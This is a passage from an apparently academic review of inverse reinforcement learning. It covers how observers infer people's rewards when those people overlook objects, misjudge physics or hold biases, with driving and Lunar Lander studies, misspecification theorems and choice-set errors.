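Drivers in this model rarely overlook anything that could ruin the trip, whatever their habits. If a parked car is directly ahead, noticing it saves about 200 points, so even a driver with a weight of −50 overlooks it less than once in $10^{64}$ trips. Every weight from −50 to 50 predicts the same driving, and the observer can't tell them apart. Noticing a cone directly ahead saves only about 8 points after subtracting the points lost to the detour. Drivers usually hit the cone if their weight is below −7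 and avoid it if their weight is above −7, so the observer can learn about a driver's weight from whether they hit it.

Objects that don't affect the route, like obstacle B in the two-obstacle maze, are uninformative too. A habit therefore shows up in behavior only when overlooking the object changes the route and the loss is small enough for the habit to outweigh it. Combinations of objects can make habits visible in more cases. For example, a driver who has missed the ice may drive onto it while avoiding a cone, so noticing the cone makes the trip worse. A driver who avoids the cone anyway must have a strong habit of noticing cones.

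If the theory is right, the poor estimates for parked cars are mostly harmless, since drivers with very different weights behave alike when the stakes are high. But real drivers do hit parked cars, and the model can explain this only as a failure to notice them. Suppose a driver notices parked cars on all 125 trips, where noticing is worth 200 points each time, but sneezes and hits one on a single trip. The best-fitting weight is about −194, which implies that the driver would overlook a parked car on virtually every trip where noticing it is worth 100 points. An observer of real people would need to allow for lapses unrelated to habit, or a single accident could dominate the estimate.

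### Can a reward imitate inattention?

Standard IRL assumes that the driver knows about the ice, so it has to explain driving over the ice as a preference. That explanation would be wrong, but it might still predict the driving accurately. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scene in which it predicts the driving inaccurately.

They generated 100 trips by a driver with weights of −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars. They gave the IRL observer the true penalties and the true reward for reaching the goal, and let it add a bonus for driving on any patch of ice and another for ice between cones. The observer could also adjust $\beta$, add a probability of acting completely at random, and change the discount rate, which affects how much a crash later in the trip matters.

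The IRL driver that best fitted the trips was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed the two patches between the cones about equally often, while the IRL driver crossed the nearer one and largely avoided the other. Even the most flexible version of IRL gave the recorded trips a clearly lower probability than attention-aware inverse planning did, though the latter had an unfair advantage because it had generated the trips.

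The bonuses probably failed because they had to be the same for both patches. Two routes across the ice that differ in risk can look equally good to a driver who hasn't noticed the ice. Suppose the risk is 2 points greater on one patch. With the same bonus for both, a noisy-rational driver who knows about the ice picks the safer patch 88 percent of the time at $\beta=1$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces this to 55 percent, close to the even split in the data, but it also makes the driver erratic everywhere else, as in the bike lane example.

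A separate bonus for each patch would remove that particular problem. In fact, if the observer can give every action in every state its own reward, it can reproduce any driver whose choices depend only on the current state and who gives every action some probability. Take Rust's version of the noisy-rational model, in which the value of a state is $V(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a\exp\{\beta Q(s,a)\}$, and set

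$$R(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The value of every state is then zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. So $Q(s,a)=R(s,a)$, and the noisy-rational formula returns exactly the policy $\pi$ that the observer started with. The experiment therefore shows that a short list of plausible bonuses can fail, but not that every reward function must fail.

However, this all-purpose reward only records what the driver did on each square, so it can't predict what the driver would do in a scene with the ice somewhere else. The bonuses for ice do carry over to new scenes, but they predict different behavior than inattention does. A driver with a 6-point bonus for a safe patch of ice would make a 4-point detour to reach it, while a driver who hasn't noticed the ice has no reason to go near it. A warning about the ice would change the inattentive driver's route but not the route of the driver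 who likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues compared the drivers only on new trips through the same scene, so they did not test how well either explanation generalizes to other scenes.

Even an unrestricted reward can't reproduce the behavior of every inattentive driver, because a construal lasts for a whole trip. For example, a driver who can keep only one of two ice patches in mind might pass through the same square between them on every trip. On half the trips, the driver avoids the nearer patch and crosses the farther one, and on the other half does the opposite. A policy based only on the current state can't take into account which patch the driver avoided earlier. The best-fitting policy of this kind avoids each patch independently half the time, which gives each of the two observed patterns a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Over 100 trips, the construal model makes the data about $10^{30}$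 times more probable. This is a better argument than the experiment against using rewards to imitate inattention, but it applies only if people's construals persist throughout a trip.

### Hiding vehicles from a trained policy

On a small grid, a computer can work out the best plan for every construal separately. In realistic traffic that would take far too long. Banerjee and colleagues instead use one policy that a computer has already learned by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator called GPUDrive. To represent a driver who has overlooked a vehicle, they delete that vehicle from the policy's input and leave it on the simulated road:

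$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\pi^*(a\mid s[C])$$

Here $s[C]$ is the traffic scene with everything outside the construal removed. The policy drives as if the removed vehicles weren't there, but the simulator still includes them when it computes what happens. In one highway scene, the policy went around a slower vehicle ahead when given all the traffic, and did much the same when given only that vehicle. When given only a vehicle behind, it drove straight for its goal and crashed.

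The team picked ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in which the driver has to yield, merge or change lanes. They considered only the 166 construals that contain a single vehicle. Simulating each one 40 times took an hour on one graphics processor. Allowing every combination of vehicles would have been impractical, because a scene with 15 vehicles has 32,768 possible construals.

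This shortcut removes much of what makes value-guided construal interesting. If every construal contains one vehicle, they all have the same complexity penalty, which cancels out of the formula, and the driver never has to decide whether another vehicle is worth keeping in mind. Banerjee and colleagues introduce their theory with the example of a sensible driver overtaking on a highway, who attends to both the car ahead and a car in the passing lane, but no construal in the Waymo test could include both cars.

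The habits in this test concern movement rather than types of object. One weight depends on how far a vehicle is from the direction in which the driver is heading, another on the angle between the two vehicles' headings, and a third on whether the vehicle is getting closer. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different weights. Each driver made eight 9-second trips through each of the ten scenes, for a total of 12 minutes of driving. The estimated weights followed the true ones closely. The researchers also varied the amount of driving from 1.5 to 75 minutes and found that the error fell little after about 12 minutes.

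Twelve minutes of driving is very little, but the conditions were favorable. The same trained policy generated the trips and was used to interpret them, and the observer was given the three habits to look for. The scenes also contained many vehicles that affected the route. Most vehicles on an ordinary drive don't, so the same amount of driving would reveal less about attention. Real people also have their own driving styles, and if someone brakes earlier than the trained policy does, the method may infer that they were attending to a different vehicle.

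### From simulated drivers to people

Banerjee and colleagues analyzed only synthetic driving. The other vehicles in the Waymo scenes followed paths recorded from real traffic, but the dataset doesn't record the drivers' steering or pedal use, so the researchers generated the actions they needed with the trained policy. They list a test on human behavior as an important next step.

Such a test would challenge the assumption that a driver keeps one construal from start to finish. A driver may overlook a merging truck for two seconds and then brake hard. A fixed construal either includes the truck the whole time or never does, so it can't predict both the late reaction and the braking. Chen and colleagues' work on people who add obstacles to their mental picture as they plan suggests that such changes in construal are common.

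Another difficulty is choosing which habits to model. Experiments support the idea that drivers' attention favors particular kinds of object. In the Psychonomic Society's *Watch out, driver! More attention paid to pedestrians facing the road*, Noah Britt describes three simulator experiments in which licensed drivers paid more attention to roadside pedestrians who faced the road. But a researcher who hadn't thought of that habit would not have given it a weight. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored an alternative in which the observer learns from data how the demonstrator plans, instead of starting from a list of biases. Banerjee and colleagues think learned habits would suit cases with plenty of behavior to learn from, though the weights would be harder to interpret.

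Later studies of real drivers have estimated other limitations. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 41 people in a driving simulator took over from an automated system as they approached roadworks, 1,312 times in all. From the last half second of driving, the paper's model estimates how noisy the driver's perception of distance is, how strongly they react to things that approach quickly, and how long they take to act. It predicted 89.5 percent of 200 collisions at least half a second ahead, compared with 41.5 percent for a similar model without these limitations. The test included only takeovers that ended in collisions, so the figures don't show how often the model would give a false alarm.

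In one of those collisions, a driver changed lanes to avoid the roadworks and collided with a car coming from behind. In Sun and colleagues' model, the collision results from increasingly noisy perception and slower reactions. The model blurs the driver's perception of all the surrounding vehicles by an amount that depends only on distance, so it can't represent someone who sees the roadworks clearly but has forgotten the car behind. Attention-aware inverse planning can represent that person, but it has no term for slow reactions.

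Sun and colleagues also compared their estimates with eye tracking. On average, more than three quarters of the periods when the model inferred unusually noisy perception overlapped with unusual eye movements. This is weaker support than it seems, because they counted any overlap as a match and their rule for scattered or narrow gaze by itself labels roughly a third of the recording unusual, so many matches would occur by chance.

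*Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026) gives a different account of why drivers miss things, in which looking away from the road is partly a choice that reflects what the driver wants. Its model uses the glances, speed and pupil size of 18 people in a simulator to estimate how distracted each one is and how much each one values a secondary task compared with safety. Some were very cautious, while others put more value on the secondary task even when highly distracted. Banerjee and colleagues fix the reward in advance, so their method would have to attribute the same behavior to a habit of attention.

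Eye tracking alone cannot show whether a driver overlooked something. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that people can shift their attention without moving their eyes. Most participants in da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' maze experiment did this. A driver can also look straight at a patch of ice and still leave it out of the plan.

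## How much a wrong model of the person costs

Every model of a demonstrator leaves something out, such as a driver's slow reactions or an opening the researcher did not think to list. A small mistake about how someone decides might lead to a small or very large mistake about what they want.

Two groups have studied this with the computer game Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. Beginners often crash, and an observer who assumes they know the physics will struggle to work out where they were trying to land.

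### Playing well in the wrong physics

Reddy and colleagues applied their idea of mistaken mental models to this game. A player who underestimates gravity fires the main engine too late, but the timing would be right if gravity were weaker. Their method first learns a player's beliefs about the physics from games where the observer knows the goal, then uses those beliefs in games where the observer doesn't.

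Each known task $i$, such as landing at a particular site, has a known reward function $R_i$. The believed dynamics $\tilde T$ are the same in every task. The value that the player gives to each action has to satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which is the noisy-rational model with $\beta=1$ and Rust's formula for the value of a state:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_i(s,a)$$

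The observer has a record of the player's actions but doesn't know $\tilde T$ or $Q_i$. A computer starts with a guess at both and adjusts them together to reduce the total

$$\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in\text{record}}-\log\pi_i(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first part is small when the values $Q_i$ make the recorded actions probable. The second part penalizes $\delta_i$, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, with weight $\rho$. Without this penalty, the values could fit the actions perfectly without constraining the believed physics.

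A player who has the left and right buttons mixed up presses right when the target is on the left, and left when it is on the right. No sensible rewards explain both choices if the player is assumed to know what the buttons do, but a single false belief does. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated players like this, on a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled buttons. Standard IRL, which assumed that the players knew what the buttons did, failed to learn their rewards. It learned them accurately when it used the beliefs the method had learned in place of the true dynamics.

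They also tried inferring the rewards and beliefs at the same time, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from known tasks. Joint inference can work when there are few unknowns. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) recovered both the mistaken beliefs and the subjective rewards of a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. The observer knew how the task worked and had to estimate only a few numbers, such as how often the animal thinks food appears and how much it dislikes walking between the boxes.

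Once the observer has the believed physics, it can also help a player without knowing the goal. When the player chooses action $a^h$, the system works out what the player expects to happen and carries out the real action that comes closest to it:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}D\big(\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a^h)\,\big\|\,T(\cdot\mid s,a')\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how different two probability distributions are. If the player fires a thruster expecting to drift one meter, but the real thruster would push the craft two, the system looks for another action that moves it about one meter.

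In the 2018 user study, 12 people each played 45 games with this help and 45 without, at nine landing sites. A slower version of the game's real physics best explained their unaided play. With help, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often ($p<0.0001$ for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84.

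The study clearly shows that the help worked, but it is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Without help, players changed their action only about once every three seconds. A player who knows the physics but can't react fast enough would also look like someone who expects a slower game. The craft also moved 30 percent more slowly with the help on, which may have made landing easier whatever the player believed. The study did not test inference of an unknown goal on real players, so the evidence for better reward inference comes only from simulations.

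Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much computation. This explanation is close to the idea of a construal.

### A tiny quirk with a large effect

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how accurate the observer's model of the demonstrator has to be. A list of numbers $\theta$ describes the reward function. In the paper's version of Lunar Lander, $\theta$ is a single number, the position of the landing pad. A demonstrator whose true reward is $\theta^*$ behaves according to $\pi^*_{\theta^*}$. The observer has a model $\hat\pi_\theta$ of how someone with reward $\theta$ would behave, and picks the estimate $\hat\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable under this model.

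To measure how wrong the model is, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)=\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}$$

If the demonstrator goes left 60 percent of the time and the model predicts 50 percent, the divergence is 0.02. If the demonstrator always goes left and the model predicts 1 percent, the divergence is 4.6. The measure is most sensitive to actions that the demonstrator often takes but to which the model gives almost no probability.

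Their instability theorem is about tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the thrust anywhere between none and full. For any record of actions, any model $\hat\pi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a possible demonstrator for whom

$$D(\pi^*_\theta\|\hat\pi_\theta)<\varepsilon\ \text{ for every state and }\theta,\quad\text{but}\quad\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2>\tfrac12\max_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

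In words, the model is almost exactly right about how the demonstrator would behave under any reward, and the inferred reward is still badly wrong. (The ½ should be ¼. An estimate in the middle of the range can't be off by more than half the range, and half squared is a quarter.)

The proof gives the demonstrator a quirk that depends on the record. Suppose the record contains a thrust of 0.7312, which is evidence under the observer's model that the pad is on the far right. The demonstrator actually wants to land on the far left, and people with that goal happen to favor thrusts in a tiny interval around 0.7312. The interval is so narrow that this preference barely changes their overall behavior, which keeps the divergence small. But it makes 0.7312 the most likely single setting for someone aiming left, so an observer who knew about the quirk would draw the opposite conclusion.

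This construction is unlikely to mislead a real observer. Narrow intervals keep the divergence small, but they also make the demonstrator very unlikely to act inside them. If the intervals contain 0.1 percent of the demonstrator's behavior, the probability that ten recorded actions all fall inside them is $10^{-30}$. Hong and colleagues also call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

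### When small errors stay small

Their other theorem gives conditions under which the error in the reward can't be much larger than the error in the model:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi^*_{\theta^*}\|\hat\pi_{\theta^*}\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error of the inferred reward over random records. The right side is the divergence under the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence with a better model also halves the upper bound on the squared error.

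The number $c$ comes from the main assumption, that choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward. For every state and action, and any two rewards $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\log\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid s)\le\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\!\top}(\theta'-\theta)-\frac c2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

This means that a graph of the log-probability against the reward bends downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person prefer vanilla.

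The formula requires more than this. Let $\theta$ be how much more someone likes chocolate. Under the noisy-rational model with $\beta=1$, they choose it with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\log p$ curves downward with curvature $p(1-p)$. At $\theta=0$ the curvature is 0.25. At $\theta=5$ they choose chocolate 99.3 percent of the time and the curvature is only 0.0066. If $\theta$ can be anywhere from −5 to 5, then $c$ is 0.0066 and the factor $2/c$ is about 300. When someone nearly always chooses chocolate, their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it, so a slight error in the model can mean a large error in $\theta$.

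Even the ice cream version can fail when the person plans. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is worth the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$, as if one road led to two shops. Going up is the best choice when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so as $\theta$ rises, an ordinary planner stops going up and later starts again.

For a demonstrator with false beliefs about the dynamics, a corollary limits the divergence itself:

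$$\mathbb E_s\big[D(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big]\le\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\|\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)-T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a step. Like the performance bound of Viano and colleagues, this bound is uninformative for an overlooked opening, where the last factor is 2. With four actions, a discount rate of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 1,600. But the divergence between two noisy-rational policies in such a task cannot exceed about 21.

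The experiments were more encouraging than the formulas. In three small grids, simulated demonstrators could stop at a nearby waypoint for 1 point or go past lava to a goal worth 3. They moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time but underestimated that risk, so they headed for the goal too readily. The observer inferred the goal's value on the assumption that they knew the risk. Its error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern for shortsighted demonstrators and, in Lunar Lander, for simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to fly.

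The researchers also recorded ten people playing. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten and gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The observer inferred the pad's position more accurately when the model contained more of the human policy.

This test makes improving a model look easier than it is. A model that is half human policy gives every action at least half its true probability, so its divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the players do. Psychologists don't improve their models by mixing in the true policy, so their models don't have this guarantee. A new model might capture players' trouble with gravity and still give almost no probability to another of their habits.

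### Blind spots and the guarantee

Blind spots violate the log-concavity condition. If someone never notices an opening, their choice doesn't depend on the reward, so the graph of the log-probability is flat and lacks the curvature the condition requires.

Log-concavity also fails when attention depends on the stakes. In Alice's example with $\alpha=0.1$, noticing the openings takes 2 points of effort. Let $\theta$ be the number of points by which she prefers the bakery. At $\theta=2$, she goes for fast food with probability 0.56. At $\theta=2.5$, the probability drops sharply to 0.08 because she now usually notices the openings. At $\theta=3$, it is 0.05. She passes the ice cream test, because a stronger preference for the bakery never makes her more likely to go for fast food. But log-concavity requires the probability at $\theta=2.5$ to be at least $\sqrt{0.56\times0.05}$, about 0.16.

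Fortunately, the guarantee needs less than the theorem assumes. With enough data, one step in the proof is sufficient by itself:

$$\frac c2\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\mathbb E_s\big[D(\pi^*_{\theta^*}\|\hat\pi_{\theta^*})\big]-\mathbb E_s\big[D(\pi^*_{\theta^*}\|\hat\pi_{\hat\theta})\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_s\big[D(\pi^*_{\theta^*}\|\hat\pi_{\theta^*})\big]$$

Only the observer's model $\hat\pi$ has to be log-concave here. How the demonstrator would have behaved with other wants doesn't matter, so their attention can jump by any amount as their wants change.

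The important quantity is then the size of the divergence. In the example of the block with a notch, the long route has 14 steps and the route through the notch has 10. The demonstrator doesn't mind squeezing through, so their true dislike of squeezing is 0 points, but they sometimes overlook the notch. A noisy-rational observer with $\beta=1$ assumes that they always see it, and estimates their dislike of squeezing on a scale from 0 to 10 points.

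| Trips on which the demonstrator overlooks the notch | Inferred dislike | Largest error the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 33 |
| 100% | 10 | 57 |

An occasional lapse does little harm. When someone overlooks the notch on one trip in ten, the actual error is only 2 points, although the guarantee already doesn't rule out any answer on the scale. But when someone never sees the notch, the observer infers the strongest dislike it can.

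Mixing in other behavior doesn't help, because it leaves the limit unchanged. If only one choice in a hundred involves a notch, the average divergence is a hundred times smaller, but so is the average curvature, since only those choices carry information about a dislike of notches.

A theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) explains why 50 percent is a turning point in the table. A noisy-rational observer with unlimited data recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if the probabilities don't follow the softmax formula. A demonstrator who usually sees the notch meets this condition, and the inferred dislike stays below the 4 points at which the long route would become better. A demonstrator who usually misses the notch doesn't meet it, so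 the noisy-rational model can't be relied on to recover the right optimal policies.

In inverse construal, an observer that models Alice's attention as depending on the stakes has the same sudden drop in its model, so the model isn't log-concave. It may be much closer to how she really decides, but the proof that a small divergence keeps the reward error small doesn't apply to it.

### What a known bias can reveal

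Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that ignoring a demonstrator's bias harmed reward inference much more than the bias itself did. They simulated demonstrators who were shortsighted, overoptimistic, too confident of controlling chance events, or biased in other ways, and had observers infer their rewards in 20 small random tasks. Observers who knew the bias did reasonably well, but those who assumed the demonstrators were noisily rational did so badly that they would sometimes have been better off ignoring the behavior and keeping their initial beliefs.

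In one example, a demonstrator on a grid can go to a nearby reward or a more distant one, but looks at most four steps ahead and so considers only the nearby one. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational sees this choice and concludes that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one.

Most of the biases had at least one setting that made a demonstrator more informative than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knew about the bias. In a driving simulation, a car has to merge into a lane behind or between two slower cars, and the observer tries to tell which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so the observer learns nothing about the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges there if speed matters little, but goes off the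 road to pass the car in front if speed matters a lot.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The observer started by assigning 25 percent probability to each of the four weights. The shortsighted driver drives worse, but in a way that depends on what they want.

Random error can be informative for the same reason. A perfect chooser always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A noisy-rational chooser with $\beta=1$ takes it 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1 point and 95 percent when it is 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the two cases apart. Too much noise makes them hard to distinguish again. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports this pattern in simulated three-player games, where inferring rewards was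 hard both when behavior was nearly random and when it was nearly deterministic.

Limited attention could also be informative in this way. Suppose one person prefers the bakery by 1 point and another by 3. If both see the openings and choose perfectly, both go to the bakery, and an observer can't tell them apart. If noticing the openings takes 2 points of effort, only the second person goes, and an observer who knows about the effort can tell who has the stronger preference.

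In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness was better than assuming none. But each simulated demonstrator had only one bias, and a real person may be shortsighted, inattentive and tired at once.

### Why the guarantees disagree

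Hong and colleagues' results suggest that better models of people will steadily lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. Their 2022 paper proved that none of the standard models is guaranteed to recover the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that even a nearly correct model may not give nearly correct answers, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022.

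The distance between two reward functions can be measured by how differently they rank all possible policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. If the assumed dynamics or discount rate differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5 on this scale.

A hypothetical landing shows how this can happen. An engine burn ends in a soft landing or a bounce, with equal chances, and the player doesn't care which, so the burn is worth 0 to them. The observer thinks the chance of a soft landing is 51 percent. It could explain the player's behavior by a reward of 490 for a soft landing and −510 for a bounce, because $0.51\times490=0.49\times510$. With the true chances, those rewards make the burn worth −10. Multiplying both rewards by 100 would fit the behavior equally well and make the burn worth −1,000.

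Rewards that depend only on the state and action rule out this example, but not the underlying problem. An observer can add a large bonus for entering a state and an equal penalty, after discounting, for leaving it, without changing the behavior it predicts. Whether the bonus and penalty cancel on average depends on the dynamics, so when the dynamics are slightly wrong, large bonuses leave large errors.

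They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in behavior can correspond to a large difference in reward. At $\beta=1$, someone who prefers left to right by 0.01 points goes left 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference does so 49.75 percent of the time. Neither person loses much if a machine gets their preference backwards. But someone with strong preferences and a very low $\beta$ would behave the same way and could lose a lot from the same mistake.

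The two groups' theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, and in Lunar Lander they leave only the position of the pad unknown, so the observer can't choose huge rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and look for the worst case. They object that data rarely identify a single reward, that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition, and that Hong and colleagues' measure of distance can be misleading. For instance, doubling every reward moves $\theta$ a long way without changing which policies are better.

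How much an error in the inferred reward matters depends on what the observer will use the reward for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine that only has to imitate a demonstrator can work with an inaccurate reward function. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, for example, a second inference method produced reward weights for the driver who planned seven steps ahead. Those weights had a similarity of only 0.35 out of 1 to the true ones, but a car that followed them in the same situation still earned 86 percent of the best possible score.

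Economists have found similar jumps in what people learn. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii that people who learn from one another's actions can all become certain of something false if they are even slightly wrong about what sorts of people they are watching. The 2026 paper finds that slight errors can also abruptly change the long-run beliefs of a single person who learns directly from events.

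Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid the worst cases by considering fewer reward functions, as Hong and colleagues in effect did. This requires the true reward to be among those that remain. If Alice knew about the openings but disliked cutting through the buildings, the reward functions that Rane and colleagues' observers consider would not include her true one.

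## When a choice is wrongly put down to ignorance

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the wrapping is dull and the shopper never notices it. An observer who thinks the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to show what can go wrong when an observer misjudges which options a person considered.

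The observer can avoid this mistake by allowing for an oversight, but an oversight can also be the wrong explanation. Another shopper might see both packets and want the flashy one, perhaps as a gift. An observer who puts that choice down to an oversight makes the error of misattributed ignorance, which means explaining a choice by assuming the person did not know or notice something, when they did know it and chose accordingly.

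### Errors about what a person considered

A person may be choosing from a different list of options than the observer assumes. Under the noisy-rational model, the observer assumes that the person could have chosen any other option on the observer's list and rejected it. If the person chooses something that isn't on that list, the observer knows the list is wrong, so Freedman and colleagues study only errors that the choice doesn't reveal.

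They sort these errors into five classes. The letter A means the best option from the two lists was among those the person considered, and B means it is only on the observer's list. The number 1 means the observer's list is too short, 2 means it is too long, and 3 means it leaves out some options and wrongly includes others. The peanut shopper is an example of B2.

To compare the classes, the researchers simulated people choosing routes through four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava and a goal worth 2 points. For each class, they drew six random pairs of lists in each grid. One observer knew which routes the person had considered, and another used the wrong list. Regret is the number of points lost by acting on the second observer's conclusions instead of the first's, so a negative regret means the error helped.

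| Class | Observer's list | Did the person consider the best option? | Reported effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too short | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too long | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too long | No | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

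The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the observer would do. The average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. One of its 24 cases had a regret of 24.7, half the total for the class.

Those disasters can happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the observer's list. Suppose someone knows only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the observer's list contains that route and several shorter, cleaner ones, but not the route the person rejected, the observer concludes that the person likes lava and long routes. In B2 the observer's list also includes whatever the person rejected, so the choice is normally better than something on it. But this only helps if the person considered at least two options. The peanut shopper noticed only one packet, and it was the worse of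 the two on the observer's list.

Freedman and colleagues also simulated a blind spot that real people might have. In a fifth grid, the simulated person thought "goal" meant the end of the trip and considered only routes that finished there. They therefore missed a route that avoided the lava and demonstrated a long one that went through it. The observer assumed that they had seen the lava-free route and rejected it. This small error about what the person had in mind led to a regret of 0.666.

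Some errors cancel out. Suppose a person would make the same choice from list $X$ as from list $Y$, and let $V(X)$ and $V(Y)$ be the returns an observer would get by using each list to interpret that choice. Mistaking $X$ for $Y$ loses $V(X)-V(Y)$, and mistaking $Y$ for $X$ loses $V(Y)-V(X)$. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average loss is zero, which is why the figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images.

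This proof gives little reassurance about blind spots. The peanut shopper would have made a different choice given the longer list, which violates the proof's main condition. The proof also requires observers to err equally often in both directions, but an observer who assumes that people see everything always errs in the same direction.

### Assuming too many options or too few

The reported effects on confidence are puzzling. An observer who thinks the person had only one option learns nothing from the choice. In these simulations the observer starts by treating every reward function as equally likely, so it would stay maximally uncertain. A list of options that is too short should therefore tend to cause underconfidence, but the paper reports the opposite.

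Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove that if a person always picks the best option they have, an observer whose list of those options is too long will be overconfident, and one whose list is too short will be underconfident. The regret figures fit this result better than the reported confidence does. In A2, the observer thinks the person turned down some extra options. Those options really are worse, so the observer learns more than the choice justifies, but what it learns is true. The published signs for confidence may be reversed.

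The two papers also give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list, because A2 errors helped slightly and long lists make B3 errors rarer, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey suggest assuming a short one. They prove that, in the worst case, an observer whose list is too long becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one whose list is too short learns nothing.

Which advice is better depends on whether the person considered the best option. Extra options on the list do little harm if they did. A long list is more harmful when the person overlooked the best option, as in most blind spots that matter, because it leads the observer to conclude that they rejected it.

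Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. A robot that compares this attempt with every possible movement concludes that the person wants to spill. Their method compares the attempt only with similar or simpler movements, such as the same movement with small random errors or fewer joystick commands. Most of these spill more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup level.

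Ten students tested the method by teaching a robot arm three tasks that they could not demonstrate properly. The method inferred the intended rewards more accurately than standard IRL did. However, the researchers had built the difficulties into the tasks, so it was always correct to treat the students' errors as unintended. If someone tilts a cup on purpose to pour a little out, the method might treat that as unintended too and produce a robot that would not pour.

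### How assumed ignorance protects a prior belief

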